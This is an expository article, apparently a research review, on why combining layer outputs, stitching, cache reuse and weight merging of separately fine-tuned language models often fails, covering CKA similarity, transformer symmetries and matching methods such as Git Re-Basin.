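# Combining layer outputs from separately fine-tuned models: why it often fails and what makes models compatible

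## What it means to combine the layer outputs of two models

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which uses arithmetic to turn one list of numbers into another. Combining the layer outputs of two networks means using numbers computed partway through one network in the computation of the other. The networks are mostly language models, usually trained further from the same published model. For example, one team might train a copy on mathematics while another trains a copy on program code, which produces two specialized models whose layers match in size one for one. Sites such as Hugging Face offer many of these models, and if they could be joined with little computation, people would not have to train a new model for every new mixture of skills. However, matching layer sizes do not guarantee that the joined layers will work together.

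### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each layer changes this vector, and its value at a given depth is the token's hidden state. The hidden state has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, and can have tens of thousands in large models.

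A layer updates the hidden state h in two steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give equations that come down to this:

m = h + Attn(h)

h_next = m + MLP(m)

Attn stands for attention, the only part of the layer that moves information between tokens. It multiplies each hidden state by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For each token, it then takes the dot products of the token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens. The softmax function turns these dot products into attention weights that add up to one, which are used to compute a weighted sum of the values. A fourth matrix turns this sum into a vector of the same length as the hidden state. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices.

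The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. A matrix U stretches the hidden state into a much longer list, a simple non-linear function σ acts on every entry, and a matrix D shrinks the list again, with constant terms b and c:

MLP(h) = D σ(U h + b) + c

In the usual design, a normalisation step also brings the hidden state to a standard size before each of the two parts. The equations omit this step because, for a fixed input, one can fold most of it into the neighbouring weights. A scaling factor remains, and it can cause some problems in mixed models because if one model adds an oversized vector, the factor shrinks everything else in the hidden state too.

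Both steps add to the hidden state rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore treat the running hidden state as a channel, which they call the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream by a linear projection and writes to it by adding a vector, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding (the vector from the first lookup) and everything the layers have written so far. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition, this makes the stream the only channel between components, across layers or across tokens. Each component uses only part of the stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes heads and MLP neurons as reading from and writing to their own subspaces through fixed linear maps. A vector from outside the model can therefore have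 the right length and still lie mostly in directions that the next layer does not read, or that have a different meaning for that layer.

### From one base model to two specialists

Pretraining produces the base model by adjusting its weights to better predict the next token in a large body of text, tens of trillions of tokens for the leading models. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, narrower dataset to produce a specialized model. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, says this seems wasteful because the weights can hold far more information than such a dataset contains.

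The common alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original matrix W and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices L and R with a scaling constant s:

W′ = W + s L R

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so it contains almost 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, L is 4,096 by 16 and R is 16 by 4,096. Together they contain about 131,000 numbers, and training changes only these. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

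In the usual set-up, which *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, L starts at zero, so the specialist begins as an exact copy of the base model. After training, one adds the product s L R permanently to W, leaving no separate adapter. Both kinds of fine-tuning therefore yield specialists whose weight matrices have the same shapes as the base model's. However, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave these matrices with very different internal structure.

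### Mixing the outputs of corresponding layers

The most literal way to combine two specialists is to run both versions of a layer on the same input and take a weighted average of the results. Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024), in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, do this with MLPs at the same depth, which they call corresponding layers. With E_A and E_B for the two MLPs (the "experts") and a for a share between 0 and 1, the formula is:

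y = a E_A(x) + (1 − a) E_B(x)

In this setup, fine-tuning changes only the MLPs, which serve as the experts, and leaves the attention weights at their base values, so the two models share everything else. In the first mixed layer, the input x is the same vector that each specialist would have received on its own. From the second mixed layer on, x contains a blend of both experts' outputs, so each expert processes a hidden state that its own model's earlier layers did not produce.

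The share need not be fixed. A small trained matrix, the router, can compute it afresh for each token:

r = softmax(W x), y = r_1 E_1(x) + r_2 E_2(x) + …

The design comes from mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, in which a layer holds several MLPs and a router selects or weights them for each token. The experts and router in these models normally train together. Pari and colleagues instead take experts that have already been trained separately, and train only the router. The router outputs one number per expert, so it can scale an expert's output but cannot rotate it or map it into a different representation. If two outputs conflict within a layer, the router can only favour one of them there.

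Averaging the two models' final predictions is much safer than combining their hidden states, whose entries have no predefined meaning. Each entry of a prediction corresponds to a known token in the vocabulary, so the meaning of the average doesn't depend on how the models work internally.

### Stitching, and reading another model's cache

Stitching joins models end to end. The lower layers of A process the text, and the upper layers of B take over from there. In the notation of *Efficient Stitchable Task Adaptation* (2023), slightly simplified:

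F(x) = Tail_B( S( Head_A(x) ) )

Head_A is model A up to some layer, Tail_B is model B from some layer to its end, and S is a stitching layer between them. S may be a small trained layer that converts A's hidden state into a form Tail_B can use, or it may pass the hidden state through unchanged. These are very different tests, so a report of successful stitching means little unless we know which was used. Swapping a block of layers from B into the middle of A requires two stitches, one from A into B and one from B back into A.

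People also combine the operations. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) proposes translating one network's features with a stitching layer and then averaging them with the other network's features.

Two models can also be combined by passing stored intermediate results from one to the other. In a language model, later tokens never change the hidden states of earlier ones, so the keys and values of the text so far can be kept in memory, in what is called the KV cache, for every later token to use. Normally the same model fills and reads the cache. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) calls the model that fills it the producer and the model that reads it the receiver, and uses the term cross-checkpoint reuse when the two have different weights (a checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights). *DroidSpeak* (2024), a system for such reuse, motivates it with the example of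 one specialist model that writes code and another that tests it. Without sharing, the tester has to reprocess the instructions and code that the writer has already processed.

With A as producer and B as receiver, one attention head computes for a new token

output = O_B V_A softmax( K_Aᵀ q_B / √n )

where q_B is B's query, K_A and V_A are A's stored keys and values, O_B is B's output matrix and n is the length of a key. The two models meet at two points in this formula. B's query against A's keys decides which tokens get attention, and B's output matrix, applied to A's values, decides what arrives from them. Either can go wrong while the other works. On the other hand B runs all of its own layers on the new tokens, so a foreign cache intrudes less than a stitch does, where every number that the upper layers receive comes from the other model.

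### Merging weights

Weight merging happens before any text goes in. It averages the two sets of weights, θ_A and θ_B, into a single model:

θ_merged = a θ_A + (1 − a) θ_B

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) made this more flexible in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, τ_A = θ_A − θ_base. One can scale task vectors, add several of them to the base model, or subtract one to weaken a behaviour. Adding half of τ_A and half of τ_B to the base weights gives the plain average. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that the merged model takes no more compute to run than either specialist. A mixture of outputs has to run both experts unless its router leaves one out.

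### Matching shapes

Any two vectors of 768 numbers can be added, and a matrix with 768 columns can multiply any vector of that length. Fine-tuning doesn't change these shapes, so the arithmetic runs for any two models fine-tuned from the same base model. Shi and colleagues note the limit of this for key-value (KV) caches, which are stored as tensors, or arrays of numbers: "matching tensor shapes are guaranteed, matching KV values are not."

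Averaging the layer outputs of two models can fail when the models store the same features in different positions. In a toy case, each hidden state has two numbers. In model A the first tracks past tense and the second tracks formal tone, and in model B the order is reversed. For an informal verb in the past tense, A's hidden state is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which either model's next layer would treat as half past and half formal. This happens without an error message, even though each model had the correct information. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) makes the same point about whole networks: even if two are identical except for the order of their neurons, plugging one directly into the other does not work. Models fine-tuned from the same base may be more compatible, because they start with the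 same arrangement of features.

### Which failure belongs to which operation

The four operations break in different places, and a failure of one is weak evidence about another. The confusion is easiest between merging weights and mixing outputs, since both look like averaging. Take two MLPs, average them half and half, and leave out σ and the constant terms to keep the algebra short. The merged block computes

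¼ (D_A U_A + D_A U_B + D_B U_A + D_B U_B) h

while the mixture of outputs is

½ (D_A U_A + D_B U_B) h

The two extra terms in the merge apply one model's second matrix to the other model's inner units. If we reorder B's inner units and change U_B and D_B to match, B computes exactly what it did before. The mixture of outputs also stays the same, but the merge changes and may become unusable. Misaligned inner units, a well-known problem when averaging the weights of independently trained networks, are therefore not a reason to avoid mixing MLP outputs.

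Some evidence does carry across. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found that for models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, the hidden states f at each layer often satisfy

f(a θ_A + (1 − a) θ_B) ≈ a f(θ_A) + (1 − a) f(θ_B)

This equation describes an observed pattern and need not always hold. Its right-hand side also averages hidden states from two models run separately from the first layer, whereas a layer-by-layer mixture feeds each average into the next layer. A successful merge is therefore at best indirect evidence that mixing the models' layer outputs would work.

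Results for the other operations are easier to classify. If an average gets worse as the specialists train longer, or as the mixed layers come from depths farther apart, that is a result about output mixing. If B's late layers fail after A's early ones, that is a result about stitching, and it shows how much late layers depend on the layers before them. Failures of cached states need one more check, because keys and values depend on the preceding text as well as on the weights. Even the model that produced a document's cache can make errors when it reuses that cache after different text, so a test must hold the context fixed to isolate the effect of the second model.

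For each of these operations, we can ask whether the two representations carry the same information, whether they use the same coordinates, and whether the receiving layers can use what they get. The answer can be yes to one question and no to another. In the toy case, the representations carried the same information in different coordinates, so a translator that swaps the two numbers would fix everything. If information is missing, no translator can supply it. Even when the information and coordinates match, the receiving layers may fail because the vectors are too large, or because the useful part lies in directions that their weights do not pick up. A similarity score such as CKA (centered kernel alignment), which ignores rotations, gives evidence about whether the information is the same but does not show whether the coordinates are. The only way to find out whether the receiving layers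 can use the representation is to run the combined model.

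## Why similar representations may not be interchangeable

The easiest way to compare two models is to give them the same inputs and compute a similarity score from their hidden states, without joining the models or training anything. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, and it has become the usual choice. However, a CKA score, whether high or low, does not establish whether two models can be mixed successfully.

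### What CKA measures

Suppose n inputs go through both models. The rows of a matrix X are the hidden states in model A, and the rows of Y are the hidden states in model B, after subtracting the mean of each column. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator equals the dot product of two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, whose entries give the dot product of each pair of inputs within one model. CKA is therefore high when inputs that lie close together in A also lie close together in B.

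Rotating or reflecting either set of hidden states, which includes reordering their entries or flipping their signs, doesn't change CKA. Neither does multiplying a whole set by a constant or adding the same vector to every hidden state in it. Stretching some features more than others does change it. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear map could not distinguish between representations with at least as many features as inputs.

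As a check, they trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting weights and matched each layer to the most similar layer in another copy. The match was at the same depth 99.3% of the time with CKA, compared with 45.4% for a score based on linear regression. Layers may be harder to match in transformers. Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, ran the same check and got 96% for ResNet-18, a convolutional image network, but only 35% for a small vision transformer.

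### Two worked examples

Let Y = −X, so that every hidden state in B is the negative of the corresponding one in A. The minus sign disappears when the numerator is squared, so CKA is exactly 1. However, the average of the two hidden states is ½X − ½X = 0 for every input, so the next layer receives no information about the text. Each model's hidden states contained all the information, and flipping the signs in one model before averaging would have preserved it.

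CKA can also be low for models that are easy to connect. Let X have 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance, scaled so that XᵀX is the identity matrix, and let Y be a copy of X with one feature multiplied by 100. Then YᵀX is a diagonal matrix with one entry of 100 and 99 entries of 1, and

CKA = (100² + 99) / (√100 × √(100⁴ + 99)) ≈ 10,099 / 100,000 ≈ 0.10

Dividing that one feature by 100 turns Y back into X exactly. The score is low because the stretched feature accounts for 99% of the variance in Y, so it dominates the comparison between inputs in B.

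How similar two representations are depends on which maps between them are allowed. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define similarity as the share of variance in one representation that the best allowed map can predict from the other, using the lower of the two directions' shares. In the example with the stretched feature, this score is about 4% if the map may only rotate and uniformly rescale the representation, and 100% if it may be any linear map. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, and the score rose in every pair as they allowed more general maps. CKA closely tracked the score for maps limited to rotation and uniform rescaling.

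They also found that when the score under a set of maps was close to 1, a stitch from the same set almost always worked. Many pairs with low scores could be stitched successfully too. These results don't help with a plain average, which lacks the translation that a stitch includes. None of the networks was a transformer.

Raw CKA values also need a baseline. For two unrelated sets of random noise with n inputs and d equally strong features, the expected score is roughly d / (n + d). With 1,000 inputs and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, that is about 0.8. Real hidden states usually have most of their variance in fewer directions, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that this inflation grows with a model's width when the number of inputs is fixed, and that searching many pairs of layers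 for the best match inflates the result further. They correct for this by shuffling the inputs of one model many times, recomputing the score each time, and counting only what exceeds the shuffled values.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows in a short derivation that irrelevant noise can have the opposite effect, lowering CKA between otherwise identical representations. More data only partly helps with such problems because, as *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) points out, CKA has no unbiased estimator.

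### How much translation to allow

When B's layers run on A's hidden states, what a success means depends on how much translation the experimenter allows on the way.

Direct reuse feeds A's hidden states into B's upper layers without translating them. If this works, the information, the coordinates and the receiving layers are all good enough for the task. If it fails, the test doesn't show which of the three was inadequate. Of the stitching tests, this one is closest to averaging or routing, which also don't translate between experts.

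A slightly more lenient test allows a rotation or reflection. Finding the best one is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which is to choose R to minimise ‖XR − Y‖ subject to RᵀR = I. The exact solution is R = U Vᵀ, where XᵀY = U S Vᵀ is the singular value decomposition. R preserves every distance and angle, so it cannot amplify a weak feature or discard a useless one. Fitting R requires no labels, so it cannot learn the task. If B works on XR but not on X, the two models' representations have much the same geometry in different coordinates.

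A trained linear stitch may also stretch, mix and delete features. Direct matching fits the stitch by least squares, so that A's translated hidden states come as close as possible to B's own. Task loss matching instead trains it through B's frozen upper layers to produce the right final answers. Success with task loss matching shows that A's hidden states contain information B can use to answer correctly after a linear map, but not that the translated states resemble anything B normally produces.

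Full retraining also lets B's upper layers change. If the joined network then performs well, we learn very little about the original models, because Bansal and colleagues found that performance after fine-tuning the whole network can't always be used to tell trained lower layers from random ones.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, tried most of this range on pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Networks joined with no translation had an average cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error) of 6.99 for one ten-class architecture and 4.69 for another. Giving all ten classes equal probability scores 2.30, so the joined networks were confidently wrong. Least-squares stitches did fairly well at many depths but very poorly at others, and rotations matched their performance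 at later layers. Stitches trained on the task did best, with near-perfect accuracy at most depths of a 20-layer ResNet. CKA did not reliably predict how well a stitched network performed.

These networks had no base model in common, so their failure at direct reuse says little about two specialists that do.

### The first stitched networks

Stitching began as a way to test whether two networks had learned the same thing. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) took AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, and replaced its lower layers with those of a donor network. One donor was trained on ImageNet, the photo collection used to train AlexNet, another on Places, a collection of scenes, and a third on a mixture of the two. They joined the two parts with a linear stitching layer trained on ImageNet.

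Without the stitching layer, the joined networks got more than 99% of images wrong, which is close to random guessing among 1,000 categories. With it, the error rates were as follows, against 43% for AlexNet alone:

| Stitch at layer | ImageNet donor | Mixed donor | Places donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

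The ImageNet column is a fairly clear example of matching information in different coordinates, since a linear map recovers most of the accuracy. The Places column suggests that later layers also differ in what they represent, although even its worst result is far better than chance.

Bansal and colleagues later turned stitching into a measurement. With A's lower layers as the head and B's upper layers as the tail, their stitching penalty is

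penalty = min over S of loss( Tail_B( S( Head_A(x) ) ) ) − loss( B(x) )

where S is a linear map that acts separately on each image position or token. The penalty has the units of the loss. A penalty of 3% means three more mistakes per hundred images, whereas it is hard to say what the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and one of 0.9 amounts to. As a control, they also stitched in the lower layers of an untrained network. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the stitch was not simply learning the task by itself.

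Bansal and colleagues found that networks with different starting weights could be joined at any depth with a penalty of at most about 3%. The same was true of a network trained with labels and one that had learned its features without them, even though their CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. Lower layers trained on 25,000 images even improved a network trained on 10,000. CKA cannot show such an improvement because it gives the same value in both directions. They took these results as evidence that successful networks learn similar representations.

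### Stitches that work without shared meaning

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) extended the test to layers at different depths. They trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and stitched all 256 ordered pairs. Late layers of A could feed almost any earlier layer of B with high accuracy, though the researchers had expected each layer to fit one or two layers at a similar depth in the other network.

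They saw two possible explanations. A's late layers might keep everything B needs, which for a classifier could be little more than the class. Or the stitch might be "hacking" B by giving it unnatural hidden states that happen to produce the right answer. They measured how far the stitched states were from the ones B normally receives, and compared this with the distance for stitches trained to imitate those states. The difference usually suggested hacking, but it was too small and inconsistent to be conclusive.

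Balogh and Jelasity stitched a ResNet-18 to itself and found that the layers after layer 1 worked as well with stitched input from layer 8 as with their normal input from layer 1. However, a detector trained to recognise unusual hidden states at layer 1 could separate stitched states from normal ones almost perfectly when the stitched states came from layer 3 or later. Task loss matching also did poorly on what should be an easy test, which is to identify each layer as most similar to itself. It was correct only 64% of the time in the ResNet and 24% in a vision transformer, while direct matching was correct every time.

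Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) argue in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that a stitch can succeed even when the two models share no relevant information. In their cleanest experiment, A had learned to classify plain coloured images and B to recognise greyscale handwritten digits. They trained and tested the stitch on the coloured images alone, with each colour assigned to a digit class, so no digit shapes entered the joined network. The joined network scored 100% on this task, while B scored 99.0% on actual digits.

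Random vectors, clustered around one random centre per class, worked just as well as model A's outputs when fed into the digit network. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, such vectors reached at least 96.6% accuracy when they entered at the third block or later, compared with 76.1% for the intact network on real images. Stitching a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8, also worked, especially in the later layers.

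Smith and colleagues attribute this to the inputs to the stitch being well clustered. The algebra supports their explanation. If ten cluster centres are linearly independent, some linear map sends them to any ten points, including ten that B's upper layers already assign to different classes. Accuracy fell when they added more noise around the centres. The control with an untrained network doesn't reveal this problem, because untrained layers don't produce such clean clusters.

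However, a network trained on images with altered textures reached at most 49% accuracy when stitched into the ordinary ImageNet network. Smith and colleagues note that such a poor result is also ambiguous, because training may have failed to find a good linear map.

### What the defenders reply

Hernandez and colleagues still favour stitching despite their own odd result. They argue that researchers understand tasks much better than they understand the geometry of hidden states, so testing whether one representation can replace another is more informative than measuring the distance between them. That seems right, but it doesn't address the experiment with the coloured images.

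Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept the objection and change the test. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until A's lower layers produce almost the same hidden state for it as for the image. They then train the stitch on these synthetic inputs, using B's own responses to them as targets. The stitch learns a map that works on real images if B also responds to each synthetic input as it would to the original image. If B relies on other features, its responses to the synthetic inputs bear little relation to the original images, and the stitch learns nothing useful.

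They tried this with a network that had learned to classify photographs from a coloured pixel that revealed the class. Ordinary stitching into a normal classifier produced high agreement at the deep layers, but under the new test agreement quickly fell to chance. Agreement stayed much higher for networks that differed only in their starting weights. This answers Smith and colleagues well, although there is no independent standard for which networks are really similar, and the experiments cover only image classifiers.

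A more demanding task also makes stitching results more trustworthy. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations are equivalent for a detailed task, they are equivalent for any coarser task derived from it, but the reverse does not hold. In their experiments, stitching looked better when the network classified inputs into 20 broad groups than into 100 classes. Stitches should therefore be less likely to succeed just by matching clusters in next-token prediction, with its vocabulary of many thousands, than in ten-way classification. This remains a prediction because none of the experiments in this dispute used language models.

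### A criterion for compatibility

Much of the dispute is about what a stitch shows about the information inside two models. For someone who wants to combine two specialists, the more practical question is whether the combined model works. Two models are compatible at a given depth and for a given operation if the combined model performs about as well as each specialist in its own domain, on inputs not used to fit the combination.

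Any claim that two models are compatible has to state whether their representations are compared directly, after a rotation, or through a trained map. For a trained map, it also has to state the training data and objective. Successful stitching with a trained map is only indirect evidence that layer outputs can be averaged or routed without translation, and so is a CKA similarity map, such as those researchers have drawn for math and code models. Stitching may also work in only one direction. Model A's lower layers can work under model B's upper layers even if the reverse fails, because A's representation may contain everything in B's and more.

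When the models being combined are specialists, their base model is a useful minimum for comparison. A combined model that only matches the base has lost whatever the fine-tuning added, even if its text is still fluent.

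## How architecture and a common base model fix the coordinates

Mixing the hidden states of two networks can fail even when the networks compute the same function. Two hidden neurons are enough to show this. Let relu(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A turns a number x into the hidden state (relu(x), relu(−x)), and its readout multiplies the entries by 1 and −1 and adds them, which gives x. Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order, so its hidden state is (relu(−x), relu(x)). Its readout weights are (−1, 1), so it also computes x.

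At x = 2, A's hidden state is (2, 0) and B's is (0, 2). Their average is (1, 1), which A's readout turns into 1 − 1 = 0. The result is also 0 for every other input. Feeding B's hidden state to A's readout without averaging gives −2. Averaging the weights also fails, because A's first-layer weights (1, −1) and B's (−1, 1) cancel, so the merged network always outputs 0. Only averaging the final outputs gives the correct value, 2.

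### Rearrangements that leave the function unchanged

Transformers allow many such rearrangements, called symmetries. In each one, some weights change the internal coordinates and others undo the change.

The neurons of an MLP can stand in any order. If P is a matrix that reorders them, one can replace U with P U, b with P b and D with D Pᵀ. Because σ acts on each entry separately, the output stays the same:

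D Pᵀ σ(P U h + P b) = D σ(U h + b)

Reordering the n neurons in each of L layers gives (n!)^L versions of the same network, as Song and Zheng note. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per MLP, and 3,072! has more than 9,000 digits. Many current models use gated MLPs, in which one matrix computes a gate that scales the output of another. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes another way to change a gated MLP's weights without changing its output, which is to multiply a neuron's ungated input weights by a constant and divide its output weights by the same constant.

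Attention heads can also take any order, because the layer adds up their outputs. There is more freedom inside each head. The query and key matrices matter only through the dot products of queries with keys, and the value and output matrices only through their product. For any invertible matrices M and N, one can therefore make the following replacements, which appear in the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025):

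W_Q → M W_Q and W_K → (Mᵀ)⁻¹ W_K

W_V → N W_V and W_O → W_O N⁻¹

Most current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which restricts M. RoPE rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position, and these rotations come between M and its inverse. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that M can then only rotate and rescale each pair of entries separately. For a head with 128 entries, that leaves 128 free numbers in M instead of 16,384. RoPE doesn't restrict N. Apart from degenerate cases, these maps and the order of the heads are the only freedom an attention layer with RoPE has. The older sinusoidal encoding, which adds a position vector to the input, doesn't restrict M or N. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that in grouped-query attention, where several query heads share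 one set of keys and values, the heads in a group must also share one M and one N.

The residual stream can be rotated or reflected by a matrix R without changing the model's output, as long as every matrix that writes to the stream applies R and every matrix that reads from it applies Rᵀ. Reordering the stream's entries and flipping their signs are special cases. R must be the same at all depths because each layer adds its output to the vector it received.

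The normalisation step must also treat all directions alike. RMSNorm, the usual choice in current language models, divides the hidden state by its root mean square, which no rotation changes. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. This multiplication depends on the axes, but one can move the gains into the next weight matrix. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) explains how to move this subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm. After these changes, the rotation is an exact symmetry.

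Whether a difference of this kind matters depends on the operation:

| Difference between the models | What it changes | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Order of MLP neurons | Values inside one MLP | Weight merging |
| Order of attention heads | Order of the cached keys and values | Weight merging, cache reuse |
| M or N inside a head | The head's keys or values | Weight merging, cache reuse |
| Rotation of the residual stream | Hidden states at every depth | Weight merging, output mixing, direct stitching |

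Rotating the residual stream does not change the cached keys and values, because W_K and W_V undo the rotation. But for averaging layer outputs or routing between them, the rotation is the only serious problem in the table.

### Why separate training runs disagree

Ordinary training doesn't favour any one order of the neurons. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual random starting weights are equally likely in every order and that gradient training treats all neurons alike. Reordering the starting weights just reorders the trained network, so which neuron learns which feature depends on the random start. The axes of the residual stream seem to be arbitrary too. When Theus and colleagues computed the rotation that best matched the weights of two separately trained transformers, the rotation's angles covered the full circle almost evenly.

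Neurons can keep the same roles across runs if the architecture makes them different from the beginning. Bürgin and colleagues study layers whose weights have the form

W_eff = F + E ∘ W

where F and E are fixed matrices that all runs share, ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and only W changes in training. A feature may then need much larger trained weights in one neuron than in another. If such differences are big enough, separate runs tend to assign the features in the same way, and one can merge their representations without any matching. Merely giving each neuron different connections may not achieve this. For example, a neuron with no connection to one pixel can often infer its brightness from other pixels, so it can still learn the same features as its neighbours.

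### Matching models after training

For models that do not share coordinates, one can try to find the rearrangement that brings them together. Researchers usually judge the result by merging the weights and measuring the loss barrier. This is the largest amount by which the loss L on the straight line between the two models exceeds a weighted average of their own losses:

barrier = max over a of [ L(a θ_A + (1 − a) θ_B) − a L(θ_A) − (1 − a) L(θ_B) ]

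Two models with similar losses and a barrier close to zero have linear mode connectivity.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) gave three algorithms for reordering one model's neurons to match another's. One compares the neurons' activations, another compares their weights, and the third searches for an order that gives the merged model a low loss. To their knowledge, they were the first to merge separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with no loss barrier. They also gave a counterexample to the theory that all trained networks lie in a single low-loss region once their neurons match.

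Reordering neurons is not enough for transformers, so Theus and colleagues also match the residual stream and the heads. Their weight matching, which needs no data, first solves the Procrustes problem for R, using the matrices that read from or write to the stream. It then pairs heads by comparing the product of their query and key matrices and the product of their value and output matrices, neither of which M and N can affect, and pairs MLP neurons with similar weights. Learned matching starts from this solution and improves it by gradient descent on the loss of the averaged model. In practice the pairings hardly change, and nearly all the improvement comes from small corrections to R.

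In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) extended learned matching by also learning M and N for each head and by transforming both models instead of holding one fixed. The table gives the loss barriers from both papers. Li and Shen use a slightly different convention, subtracting the plain average of the two models' losses.

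| Models and test data | Source | No matching | Weight matching | Learned matching | Learned on both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | Theus and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 | – |
| Small GPT-2 models, BookCorpus | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 | – |
| Large vision transformers, ImageNet | Li and Shen | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters, WikiText | Li and Shen | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
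| Pythia, 1 billion parameters, WikiText | Li and Shen | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Pythia is a family of research models from EleutherAI. In each pair, one model was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a deduplicated copy. For the smaller pair, the direct average had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of about 36,000 on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, while each original model had a perplexity of about 70. After matching, the worst mixture on the path between them had a perplexity of 82. Matching also reduced the barrier from 3.74 to 0.18 for a pair of Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters, but only from 8.10 to 1.53 for two OLMo models with 7 billion parameters.

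Better coordinates probably don't account for all of this improvement. Li and Shen learned the matching on WikiText's training articles, and some mixtures did better on its test articles than either original. In the 6.9-billion-parameter pair, a mixture with 10% of one model had a perplexity of 9.7, compared with about 13 for the originals. The matching therefore seems to have also adapted the mixtures to Wikipedia text. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the matched average of the 1-billion-parameter pair got 64% right, compared with 36% for the direct average and 84% for an original model. Arbitrary coordinates explain much of why separately trained models are hard to merge, but these models differ in other ways too.

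Tran and colleagues tested how much of a model has to stay the same for matching to work. They took trained transformers, reset part of each one to random weights, and retrained only that part with several random seeds. Matching reliably removed the barrier when that part was the first attention layer or all the attention layers. When they reset and retrained the whole model, matching worked only on small datasets and failed on ImageNet and three large text datasets.

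The successes make sense because the frozen layers still take inputs and produce outputs in their original coordinates, so a new layer must use the same coordinates to work with them. The failures are harder to interpret because, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge, there is generally no way to certify that a matching is the best available. They also matched models by their weights alone, and weight matching did badly in Li and Shen's experiments too.

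### What matching cannot change

Hidden states of different lengths cannot be added at all. Theus and colleagues combined two vision transformers of widths 256 and 512 by first mapping the narrower residual stream into the wider one with a rectangular matrix that preserves lengths and angles. The loss rose noticeably near the smaller model, and they found a path with no barrier only by shifting the mixture towards the larger one.

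If two models have different tokenizers, one may have a single hidden state for a word where the other has two, so there is no obvious pair of vectors to average. Li and Shen therefore limit their method mainly to models with compatible tokenizers, architectures and dimensions.

Differences in position encoding can also make models incompatible, especially when one model reads another's cache. RoPE rotates pairs of entries in the query and key vectors as the position increases, with different pairs rotating at different speeds. If two models use different speeds, the dot product of one model's query with the other's key no longer correctly reflects the distance between the tokens. Developers sometimes change these speeds to give a model a longer context window, so a specialist's speeds can differ even from those of its own base model.

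### Why fine-tuning keeps the base model's coordinates

Fine-tuning normally doesn't change the model's width, tokenizer or position encoding. It also starts from weights that already determine what each neuron does and what each direction in the residual stream represents.

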